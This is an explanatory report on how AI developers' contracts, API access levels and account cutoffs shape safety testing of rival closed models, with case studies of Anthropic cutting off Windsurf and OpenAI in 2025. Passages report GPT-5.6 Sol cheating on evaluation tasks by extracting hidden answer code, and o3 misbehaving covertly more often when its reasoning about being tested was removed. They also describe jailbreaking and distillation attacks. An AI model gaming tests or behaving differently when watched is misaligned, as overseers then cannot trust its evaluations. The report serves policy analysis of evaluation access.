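# Terms of service and API cutoffs as obstacles to testing rival AI models

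## How one developer gets to test another's model

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compare one another's models with their own and sometimes test them for dangerous behavior. They usually do this as paying customers, under contracts that forbid using the service to build a competing product, and the seller can close their accounts. In 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models, and in 2026 OpenAI cut off access for Cursor, a maker of coding tools. How much these restrictions hinder safety testing depends a good deal on who is testing and what kind of access they need.

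The customer's weak position follows from how developers sell their models. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns a prompt into a useful reply. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, from closed models, which outsiders can reach only through an interface the owner controls. Anyone with a copy of an open model can keep testing it even if its developer objects. A closed model stays on computers belonging to its owner or a cloud provider, which receive the customer's prompt and send back the reply, or output.

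Most large-scale testing of closed models goes through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets a customer's software send thousands of prompts and collect the outputs. The customer can use the model but does not get a copy of it. The model's owner receives every request, can tell which account sent it, and can refuse later ones.

### Three uses that look the same to the seller

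A developer might send 5,000 faulty programs to a rival's model and ask for repairs. If the developer scores the repairs and reports the result, it has run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. If some of the tasks contain an opening to cheat and the developer checks whether the model takes it, that is a safety test, which looks for behavior or abilities that could do harm. If the developer trains its own model to produce the same repairs, that is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it takes on the other's abilities. In all three cases, the rival receives 5,000 programs and sends back 5,000 repairs. It cannot directly observe what the developer was looking for or what the developer does with the repairs, which is how the three uses differ.

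A single test run can both measure a model's ability and reveal a safety problem. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a suite of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The cheating was a safety problem, and it also made the estimate unreliable, because the time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

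It is also unclear what counts as using a rival's model to improve one's own. A developer can see from a benchmark table where the rival is ahead and assign engineers to that area, without training on the rival's outputs. Distillation originally meant training a weaker model to match the full set of probabilities that a stronger one assigns to possible answers. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that this cannot be done through commercial APIs, because they do not expose the information it needs. People now use the word for training on the text a model returns. That overlaps with the use of synthetic data, meaning training material written by a model, which Lambert describes as perhaps the most useful everyday method for improving models.

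A seller can try to tell the uses apart by looking for patterns across prompts and accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of copying from its Claude models and gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. The prompt is harmless on its own, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability.

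Some of those warning signs would also fit a safety test. Test suites are repetitive by design and often concentrate on a single behavior. Anthropic also watches for prompts that draw out a model's step-by-step reasoning, because such reasoning makes good training material, but safety testers want it too. A tester that works openly from one account in its own name lacks the strongest warning sign, a network of false accounts. But knowing who the tester is does not rule out a commercial purpose, since a rival developer could plausibly make commercial use of the answers to almost any prompt.

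### Levels of access

What a tester can find out depends on how far the owner lets it in. From least to most:

1. The public product, such as a chat app. The tester learns how the finished system treats an ordinary user, though not how much of that behavior comes from the model and how much from the instructions and filters around it.
2. The API. The tester's software can repeat a trial thousands of times, supply its own instructions and connect the model to tools, which makes it possible to estimate how often the released model misbehaves.
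3. The API with safeguards relaxed. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and account rules that a developer places around a model to block harmful use. With some of them off, the tester learns what the model could do for someone who had found a way past them.
4. Models not yet released. The tester can find a fault while the owner still has time to fix it or hold the model back.
5. The weights. The tester can study the model's internal activity as it works, and can retrain it to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting does not reach.

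Levels of access can be ranked only roughly. An owner can offer an unreleased model but leave every filter on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an owner can also let testers inspect a model's internals through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers. Researchers therefore often use a coarser scale. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some further access, such as the probabilities behind each word or the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access opens the whole model to the tester.

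When a model fails to answer a dangerous question, a tester with ordinary API access may not know whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which compared four models on chemical weapons. They had no unprotected versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to pass the filters. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that a real attacker might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o showed about the same knowledge, with 70 to 75% of answers correct, yet GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Outsiders could learn this without special access, but only an unprotected model could have shown how well the mild questions stood in for the dangerous ones.

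A harder problem is that models increasingly recognize tests. Apollo Research, which specializes in deception by AI models, describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3 in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When the researchers edited the model's written reasoning to remove passages speculating that it was in a test, the rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Nobody can make that edit through a standard API. Apollo has an interest in arguing for deeper access, since evaluation is its business, but the figures suggest that a tester with only black-box access may judge a model too favorably.

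Time limits what testers learn at any level. Charnock and colleagues cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, and note that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. The biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A tester can run its existing tests in a few days, but designing new ones for an unfamiliar model takes longer.

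### Who does the testing

A rival developer normally has second-level access, meaning whatever API access it can buy. Cross-lab testing, in which one developer runs its own tests on another's model, can reach the third level if the two companies agree. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, each relaxed some safeguards for the other. OpenAI ran all its tests of Claude over a public API (OpenAI, 2025).

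Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo often get more access than rival developers, because they do not sell competing models and will sign confidentiality agreements. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and information about internal incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that some outside testers of GPT-5 could use a "helpful-only" or base version, which lacks the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

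Evaluators give up some independence in exchange for such access. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It also warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. The evaluation reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also suggest this trade-off. Of 15 reports up to September 2026, METR marks three as having no company involvement, and all three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their models' weights. Every report on a closed model was done in partnership with the developer, though this may partly reflect METR's preferences, since it says it sometimes tests released models without the developer.

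Government institutes have expertise and some political influence, but in Britain and the United States they have mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with leading developers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that its own testing had confirmed them.

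Unaffiliated researchers, many of them academics, have the least access. In a 2024 article for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues described people who had to either wait on unresponsive researcher-access programs or test from an ordinary account in breach of its terms. Only a fairly small group that the companies had picked had legal permission to probe the models.

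A newer arrangement lets outside evaluators examine the company as well as its model. After leading developers promised in September 2026 to give such evaluators access like that of employees, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced a first phase with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) outlines a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI examining training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Even so, a competitor could expect far less access,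 and none of the four organizations is a rival developer.

### How an owner controls access

A model's owner can restrict testing first through its contract and then, more bluntly, by suspending accounts. If it suspects a breach, it can close an account at once, without first persuading anyone that its reading of the contract is right. Longpre and colleagues found little transparency about when companies do this and no formal way to appeal. They also noted that researchers who need an account for other work may avoid risky tests for fear of losing it.

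A model's owner can also refuse to sell access. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Identity checks enforce such refusals, and they can affect testers as well as copiers. After the copying campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because impostors had most often used those routes, which genuine researchers also use.

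Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits, which cap how much an account can send in a given period, can leave a tester with too few trials for a statistically meaningful result. Rare failures are the most likely to be missed. The most complete of these controls is limited release, in which a developer keeps a model inside its own products or offers it only to chosen customers. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling API access altogether, because the business depends on it.

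Testers with privileged access can also face restrictions on what they publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. An ordinary API customer that has signed no confidentiality agreement knows less than an invited evaluator but does not have to submit its report for approval.

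### What a rival might find

A developer knows its own model better than any outsider does, but a competitor may notice problems it misses. Hurel and colleagues think that the pace and commercial pressure of the work leave developers open to blind spots despite good intentions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to use outside testers. After the 2025 exchange, OpenAI pointed to some of Anthropic's scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing, as outside its own priority areas. A rival developer also has a large staff, test suites built for models of similar strength, and its own models for comparison, which few academics have.

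However, those suites can miss problems too. OpenAI cautioned that the prompts in one of its tests came from people attacking OpenAI's models, so replaying them against Claude could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. A competitor also gains when the model it is testing does badly, so others will want to see its methods before trusting its results.

The tester also takes a risk. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy from the model's owner, for instance to keep their test questions secret. A tester using an API sends every question to the owner's computers. If the owner trained on those questions, its model would score better without necessarily being safer. A tester that is a rival developer would also reveal to a competitor how it tests.

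## What the developers' contracts forbid

A business that buys API access accepts the seller's standard contract, often by clicking a button. The contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all contain a non-compete clause, which forbids customers from using a model or its output to build something that competes with the seller. How much testing each clause rules out depends on its wording and on the accompanying rules about safeguards and publication.

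### Four non-compete clauses

Clause D.4 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbids customers from accessing the service "to build a competing product or service", and gives training a competing AI model as an example. It also forbids them from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so. The published terms show no version date. They bind a customer from the day it first accepts them or uses the service, and Anthropic can change them on 30 days' notice.

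OpenAI restricts what customers can do with its model's replies. Clause 3.3(e) of its May 2025 Services Agreement forbids them to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products and services, unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to such agreements, records a newer version that took effect on January 1, 2026, and found the same date on the agreement in October. The May 2025 wording can still govern older customers, because updates generally do not apply to order forms signed before OpenAI announced them. The newer version's wording may differ, so customers on that version would need to check it.

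Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since March 23, forbid customers from using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services".

xAI, which makes the Grok models, now contracts under the name SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, and spreads its restrictions over two documents. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on October 27, forbid customers to train any AI system on Grok's output unless their order form permits it. That holds whether or not the system would compete with Grok. An acceptable use policy, which SpaceXSI makes part of the contract, also bars using the service or its output to develop competing models or products, or to help anyone else develop them.

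### Why a ban on a purpose reaches further

Suppose a rival developer sends 5,000 faulty programs to Claude to find out which kinds of bug its own unfinished model should learn to fix, then drops the project and deletes the replies. The rival has arguably still breached Anthropic's clause, because it accessed the service to build a competing product. If it had sent the programs to OpenAI, it would probably not have breached OpenAI's terms, because it used no output to develop anything.

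OpenAI and Anthropic would also need different evidence to show that a customer had breached their bans. OpenAI would need some sign that its model's output had gone into a competing model. Anthropic would need to show what the customer intended, and the customer's identity is some evidence of that. A company that sells its own chatbot will find it hard to prove that it had no competitive purpose in studying Claude.

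Anthropic's clause is also broader, because it applies to any competing product or service, whereas OpenAI's applies only to competing AI models. Anthropic's clause would cover a company that trains no models but uses Claude to write a coding assistant that competes with Anthropic's own. OpenAI's clause 3.3(e) would not cover the equivalent use of an OpenAI model.

A ban on output reaches further than a ban on access only when a customer decides to build a competitor after getting the output. For example, a company might use a model to answer customer emails for a year, then decide to train a competing chatbot on the saved replies. The company had no such plan when it used the model, so Anthropic would have to stretch the word "access" to cover the later training. OpenAI's clause 3.3 covers it directly, at least while the contract lasts. The clause is not on the agreement's list of those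 that survive termination, so it is unclear whether it binds a former customer who trains on saved output.

Google's clause falls between these two. It applies to use of the service, so Google doesn't have to show that any output went into a model, but it covers only competing models. SpaceXSI's policy is the broadest because it covers both the service and its output, and both models and products.

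The contracts do not define "build" or "develop", and how much they forbid depends on how those words are read. On a narrow reading, the words cover only material that goes into the new product, such as training data. Anthropic's two examples, training a competing model and reselling the service, fit that reading. On a broad reading, the words also cover tests that engineers use to decide what to work on next. The broad reading seems to fit Anthropic's text better, because under clause M.6 "including" does not limit what comes before it.

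An independent tester that sells no AI products faces less risk from these clauses, but still some. If an evaluator tested Claude for a rival developer and privately told it which abilities to match, Anthropic could say the evaluator was supporting the rival's attempt to compete. An evaluator that only publishes a paper, which rivals then read, is in a much stronger position. SpaceXSI's ban on training any AI system affects academics more directly. A university group that trained a small model on Grok's replies to spot dangerous ones automatically would need permission in its order form, even though it competes with nobody.

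OpenAI's terms are less restrictive here because they include a Permitted Exception. Customers may use output to build models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided they do not distribute them or offer them commercially. A tester could train a classifier on thousands of replies from OpenAI's models to pick out the deceptive ones. If the tester shared the classifier with other testers, the exception would no longer apply, and the tester would have to argue that the classifier does not compete with anything OpenAI offers. The exception also lets customers use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models (train them further on extra data) through OpenAI's service.

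A rival might argue that the same exception covers a reward model, which scores another model's answers so that training can reinforce the better ones. A reward model sorts answers into better and worse, and a developer can keep it in-house. But the exception covers only the classifier, and a reward model is used to improve a chatbot that may compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI could reasonably object that its output was still being used, indirectly, to develop a competitor.

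### Getting past safeguards

Clause 3.3(h) of OpenAI's agreement forbids customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI's older *Business Terms* contained the same ban on competing models, with the same exception, but nothing about bypassing safety measures.

This makes no difference to many safety tests. METR's software tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did not require anyone to defeat a filter. But the chemical-weapons comparison by Bowen and colleagues relied on imitating a real attacker, and anyone who did the same on an ordinary OpenAI account today would risk breaching its terms.

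Google also forbids attempts to bypass its safety features, but it lets customers choose their own safety settings, so a tester can turn some filters down without breaking the rules. Google reserves the right to review applications that use looser settings. SpaceXSI forbids customers from circumventing safeguards unless they have written consent or belong to an "official Red Team", a group authorized to attack the system in search of weaknesses.

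Anthropic's clause D.4 does not mention safeguards, but that is only weak evidence that testing them is allowed. The contract also binds customers to a separate Usage Policy, and Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes the service is under attack. A tester planning to jailbreak Claude (trick it into ignoring its safety training) would need to check the policy and would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

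OpenAI's agreement also limits how a tester can scale up. Customers may not bypass rate limits or buy, sell or transfer API keys, the credentials that identify an account. A tester who reaches a rate limit therefore cannot finish the tests with another customer's key.

The bans on reverse engineering are less of an obstacle. OpenAI's definition covers attempts to discover the service's source code or underlying components, and "model extraction", which means reconstructing a model from its answers. Sending a model difficult prompts and recording how it behaves is neither of these. But the bans might cover some privacy tests. To check whether a model will recite personal information from its training data, a researcher has to try to make it do so, and Google forbids any attempt to extract the "underlying data" of its service. Tests that try to reveal a model's hidden reasoning might also fall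 under OpenAI's definition.

### Benchmarking and publishing the results

None of these current agreements explicitly bans benchmarking. An earlier xAI agreement, the *Terms of Service* (2026) dated May 12, forbade customers to use any tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services", a kind of ban with a long history in software licensing. The October terms that replaced it under the SpaceXSI name omit the ban. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override its Services Agreement where the two conflict, also contain no such ban, and they describe early versions of OpenAI's services as available "to allow testing and evaluation".

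The terms therefore generally allow benchmarking by itself, and restrict a rival mainly when it uses the results in its own development. Other clauses support this reading: Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all make the customer responsible for checking whether the model's output is good enough for the customer's purposes, which is difficult without some kind of test. xAI's May terms required customers to evaluate the accuracy of Grok's output but barred them from benchmarking the service that produced it.

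Publishing a score can be harder than obtaining it. Clause 10 of OpenAI's agreement bars each party from putting the other's name or logo on its website, media or marketing materials without written permission. Read literally, this would cover a comparison table with a column headed "OpenAI". The clause's heading, "No Publicity", suggests OpenAI was more concerned with customers advertising the relationship. A table that named only the model might avoid the problem. SpaceXSI's equivalent clause also covers trademarks, so leaving out the company's name may not be enough.

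SpaceXSI's terms create a more serious obstacle by treating "performance information relating to the Services" as SpaceXSI's confidential information, which customers may not disclose. If that includes scores customers measure themselves, they still can't publish benchmarks, even though the company has dropped its ban on benchmarking. The wording also supports the opposing argument that confidential information means information one party discloses to the other, whereas the customer worked out the score itself from output it owns.

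Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, which apply to some products in its cloud service that it has not yet fully released, generally limit customers to evaluation and testing and forbid them to show the output to third parties. A tester could run a full safety test and still be unable to publish the transcripts that would let others check it. Google reduces the practical effect by exempting paid preview products and a list of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them through its agent platform.

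Anthropic's publicity clause lets the company name its customers unless they opt out. It does not restrict what customers publish. However, Anthropic transfers its rights in the output only to customers who comply with its terms, so a tester that broke the terms might have a weaker claim to the transcripts it wants to publish.

### Five things a rival might do

The table shows how the contracts apply to a rival developer with an ordinary paid account and no special permission. The entries are interpretations of the wording and do not cover whether a court would enforce it.

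| What the rival does | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a benchmark score | Allowed | Unclear: the publicity clause restricts use of OpenAI's name | Allowed | Unclear: "performance information" is confidential |
| Runs safety tests, leaving the safeguards alone, and reports the results to the owner | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Compares the model with its own unreleased model and fixes the weaknesses it finds | Forbidden if that was the reason for the access | Unclear: depends on how it uses the output | Forbidden if that was the reason for the use | Forbidden if that was the reason for the use |
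| Uses the model to grade its own model's answers during training | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tries to get past the safeguards to see what the model would do | Unclear: depends on the Usage Policy | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden without written consent |

The comparison with an unreleased model is the most disputable row, and developers have an obvious reason to make that comparison. The "forbidden" entries assume the broad reading of "build" and "develop". On the narrow reading, they would change to "allowed" if none of the rival model's output went into the new model.

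Whether a test breaches OpenAI's terms depends on what the rival's engineers do with the results. Suppose OpenAI's model repairs 80% of the faulty programs in a test and the rival's model repairs 60%. If the engineers respond by writing new training exercises themselves, they have used little more than a number calculated from the output. If they study OpenAI's successful repairs and teach their own model the same techniques, OpenAI has a much stronger case that they breached its terms.

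Grading is a clearer case because a grade is text that the model returns, which makes it output even if it is a single digit. A developer that trains its own model to earn higher grades is therefore using that output to develop a competitor.

Grading done for safety is an awkward case. A developer might ask Claude to read transcripts of the developer's own model at work and flag any sign of deception. If it then used those flags to train the model to deceive less, the model would be safer, but the developer would still have used Claude to build a competing product, and none of the four non-compete clauses makes an exception for safety work. The developer would have a better defense, particularly under OpenAI's clause, if it used the flags only to decide whether its finished model was fit for release.

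Reporting a problem privately to the model's owner is the safest course, but the tester can lose some control over its own work. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms let them freely use any feedback they receive. SpaceXSI takes ownership of the feedback it receives, including the intellectual property rights. A rival that sent SpaceXSI a detailed plan for fixing Grok would lose ownership of the plan, so it might want to describe only the fault.

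The contracts offer testers some protection against a developer that trains on their test questions. Anthropic promises not to train on business customers' prompts and outputs. OpenAI makes a similar promise unless the customer agrees otherwise, and SpaceXSI makes one subject to the customer's settings. Google promises not to use paying customers' prompts to improve its products, but it does use free-tier prompts that way, and human reviewers may read them. A tester who uses Gemini's free tier could therefore spoil the test for later models.

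### Suspension, termination and damages

Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's access if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer is violating the use restrictions. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer fixes the problem, but it accepts no liability for losses in the meantime. It can also ask customers to verify their identity and explain their use of the service, to check that they are following the Usage Policy.

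OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates the agreement or its policies, or whose use creates a security risk or a credible risk of harm. It must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, though it can skip the warning when necessary. SpaceXSI must give a customer at least two business days to correct a breach, except in urgent or repeated cases, whereas xAI's May terms allowed immediate suspension. Google covers suspension in its general API terms, not in the additional terms that customers also accept.

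SpaceXSI can also slow down or block particular prompts and replies without notice if it reasonably suspects a violation. This could be worse for a tester than losing the account, because the results might look complete. The tester could mistake a blocked reply for a refusal by the model, which would make Grok appear safer than it is.

Anthropic and SpaceXSI can each end a contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice, though SpaceXSI must then refund unused prepaid fees. This right may matter more to a rival than any of the bans. Either company could drop a competitor that had run only permitted tests, and the competitor would have no contractual complaint. A month might be long enough to finish a round of testing, but the competitor could not repeat the tests on the next model. OpenAI's agreement gives it no such general right. OpenAI can decline to renew, or it can terminate if the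 customer leaves a serious breach uncorrected for 30 days, becomes insolvent or ceases business.

A tester that breaks the rules could also owe money. Under OpenAI's agreement, neither side can normally claim indirect losses, such as lost profits. A customer loses that protection if it breaches any part of clause 3.3, including the bans on bypassing safeguards and building a competing model. A separate cap limits the customer's total liability to what it paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, so a small laboratory that had spent $20,000 would normally owe no more than that. But the cap does not apply to willful misconduct, which could include jailbreaking because it is usually deliberate.

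Anthropic's liability terms are milder. They exclude indirect losses even when a customer breaches clause D.4, and cap damages at 12 months' fees. The main exception is that the customer must cover third-party claims against Anthropic that result from the breach. SpaceXSI also excludes most indirect losses, but removes its cap on damages for breaches of its acceptable use policy, which contains both the ban on competing products and the rule about safeguards.

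These disputes are unlikely to settle what the clauses mean for everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to private arbitration, although either company can ask a court to stop a customer's conduct. Arbitrators' decisions often stay confidential, so even if a rival won an argument about what "build" means, other testers might never learn of it.

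## Anthropic cuts off Windsurf and OpenAI in 2025

Anthropic restricted two companies' access to Claude in the summer of 2025. In June it cut most of its supply to Windsurf, a startup whose code editor lets programmers choose among several developers' models. On August 1, news broke that it had also ended OpenAI's access, saying OpenAI had broken its terms. The Windsurf dispute concerned supply, not testing. Windsurf resold Claude to programmers, and Anthropic did not publicly accuse it of breaking any rule. OpenAI was testing Claude, partly for safety, and Anthropic said this kind of testing could continue.

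### Windsurf loses its direct supply

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude 4 without giving Windsurf direct access to the new models. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) reported that three other coding tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, had access from the first day. The press had been reporting since April that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, for a reported $3 billion, but the headline was wrong to call it acquired because the purchase never went through.

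In early June Anthropic told Windsurf that it would also cut nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought directly for three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the "Thinking" version of 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf's announcement, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of Cognition, with which it later merged, said the company had less than a week's notice. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Windsurf had "less than five days", according to The Mainstream's *Windsurf CEO Blasts Anthropic for Cutting Claude 3 Access* (2025). Mohan also said that Windsurf had offered to pay for the full capacity.

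Claude stayed available in the editor because Windsurf quickly bought more capacity from other companies that run Claude on their computers and sell access to it. Mohan soon believed that Windsurf had enough for the near term. People on the free plan or a trial lost direct access to the older Claude models and had to bring their own key, which meant opening an account with Anthropic, paying it directly and connecting that account to Windsurf. Everyone who wanted Claude Sonnet 4 had to do the same. Developers complained that this was more expensive and more complicated. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw some of them away from Claude.

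Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the decision at a conference that week. The main reason was Windsurf's reported sale, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to supply Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity, although more was coming from Amazon, and wanted to concentrate on customers who would stay.

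These reasons are compatible, since a supplier that can't serve everyone has to choose, and a customer about to join a rival is an obvious one to drop. But scarcity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf while supplying its new models to Cursor, Devin and Copilot. Competition between coding tools doesn't explain it either, because all four compete with Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. The difference was that OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf.

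The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might also have wanted to keep Claude's output from reaching OpenAI. Letting people use Claude inside Windsurf with their own keys would have left a large gap in that protection. The arrangement makes more sense if Anthropic mainly objected to OpenAI reselling Claude.

The sale to OpenAI then fell through. Windsurf's executives and key staff went to Google, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, the maker of Devin. By July 16, about six weeks after the cutoff, all paying Windsurf customers had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have had more computing capacity by then, but the quick return of access supports Kaplan's account that OpenAI was the main reason for the cutoff.

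Windsurf lost its supply because of a purchase that never happened, even though it had offered to pay and there was no alleged breach. Windsurf may have negotiated its own contract, but even the 30 days' notice in Anthropic's current standard terms might not have helped, because it applies to ending a contract and Anthropic only reduced the amount it sold. A tester in the same position could keep a valid contract and still be unable to finish a large test.

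A seller can also exclude a customer without withdrawing existing access, by withholding a new model. Anthropic did this when it left Windsurf out of the Claude 4 launch. Such an exclusion would matter a great deal to a safety tester, who usually wants to examine the newest model while people are still deciding whether to trust it. Buying through another provider might help, as it did for Windsurf, if that provider has the new model and will sell it to a competitor of the model's developer.

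### OpenAI loses access just before GPT-5

WIRED broke the news of the OpenAI cutoff on August 1, 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was systematically comparing Claude with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and Claude's handling of prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

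Anthropic's complaint, however, was about Claude Code, which writes and edits software for programmers. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The relevant term bans using Claude to build a competing product.

Nulty's statement did not specify what OpenAI's staff had done with Claude Code. If they had used it to write parts of ChatGPT, or the software that trains OpenAI's models, they had built a competing product with Claude under any reading of the clause. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) instead describes engineers using Claude Code to test GPT-5. To show a violation in that case, Anthropic would need the broad reading of "build", which includes tests that guide development. Nulty did not accuse OpenAI of training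 GPT-5 on Claude's output.

Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, defended the company's testing, saying it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. In the rest of her statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*, she said OpenAI respected the decision but found it "disappointing considering our API remains available to them".

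Wong did not mention Claude Code, so the two companies were partly discussing different conduct. OpenAI's researchers could have been running ordinary comparisons while its programmers were using Claude Code to write software for ChatGPT. Crouse reports that OpenAI said it used the API to benchmark progress and not to work on its own code, but Wong's quoted words don't go that far. An industry custom would not excuse a breach of contract, but it could help OpenAI argue that nobody understood "build" to include benchmarking. Anthropic made that argument easier by agreeing that benchmarking rivals was standard practice.

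The timing made the decision look motivated by competition. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August and was reportedly trying to beat its rivals at programming, where Claude Code was ahead. But if Anthropic wanted to stop OpenAI from using Claude to improve GPT-5, it acted very late, because a model days from release has already had most of its training. The cutoff could do more to hinder last-minute comparisons and work on later models.

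Computing capacity may have played a part too. Anthropic had restricted Claude Code for all its customers only a day earlier, citing rapid growth and violations of its terms (Ali, 2025, *Anthropic cuts OpenAI’s Claude API access over alleged terms-of-service breach*). Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, gave "heavy usage" of Claude Code by OpenAI's technical staff as a reason for the cutoff, alongside the breach. Heavy use would be a reason to limit Claude Code, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also closed the API that OpenAI used for testing.

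### The exception for benchmarking and safety

Anthropic told WIRED that it would continue to provide API access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". Crouse took this as a promise to OpenAI, but The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify.

McAllister's comments support Crouse's reading. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces an exchange that began when Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI mocked Anthropic for refusing to let others working on advanced AI talk to its "helpful, harmless, and honest model". McAllister replied that McLaughlin might not have the full context, explained why Anthropic had cut OpenAI off, and added, "We're going to continue providing API access for safety evals and benchmarking." Since McAllister was answering an OpenAI employee about OpenAI's access, this probably included OpenAI, though the only source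 is one staff member's social media post.

Four weeks later the two companies published the results of the safety tests they had run on each other's models that summer. *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the cutoff had affected a different OpenAI team from the one that ran the tests. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the cutoff and the joint tests were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. His remark is a little puzzling, because if the exception was already working for OpenAI, its safety researchers had access and he had less reason to present it as a hope.

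The accounts also disagree about how much of OpenAI's access Anthropic cut off. Gülen says one team lost access, whereas Wong spoke of "our API access" and The Decoder concluded that OpenAI no longer had any. Anthropic may have cut off everyone and then restored some accounts, or it may never have cut off the safety team. The difference would have mattered to OpenAI's safety researchers, because a few weeks without access can mean missing the release of a new model.

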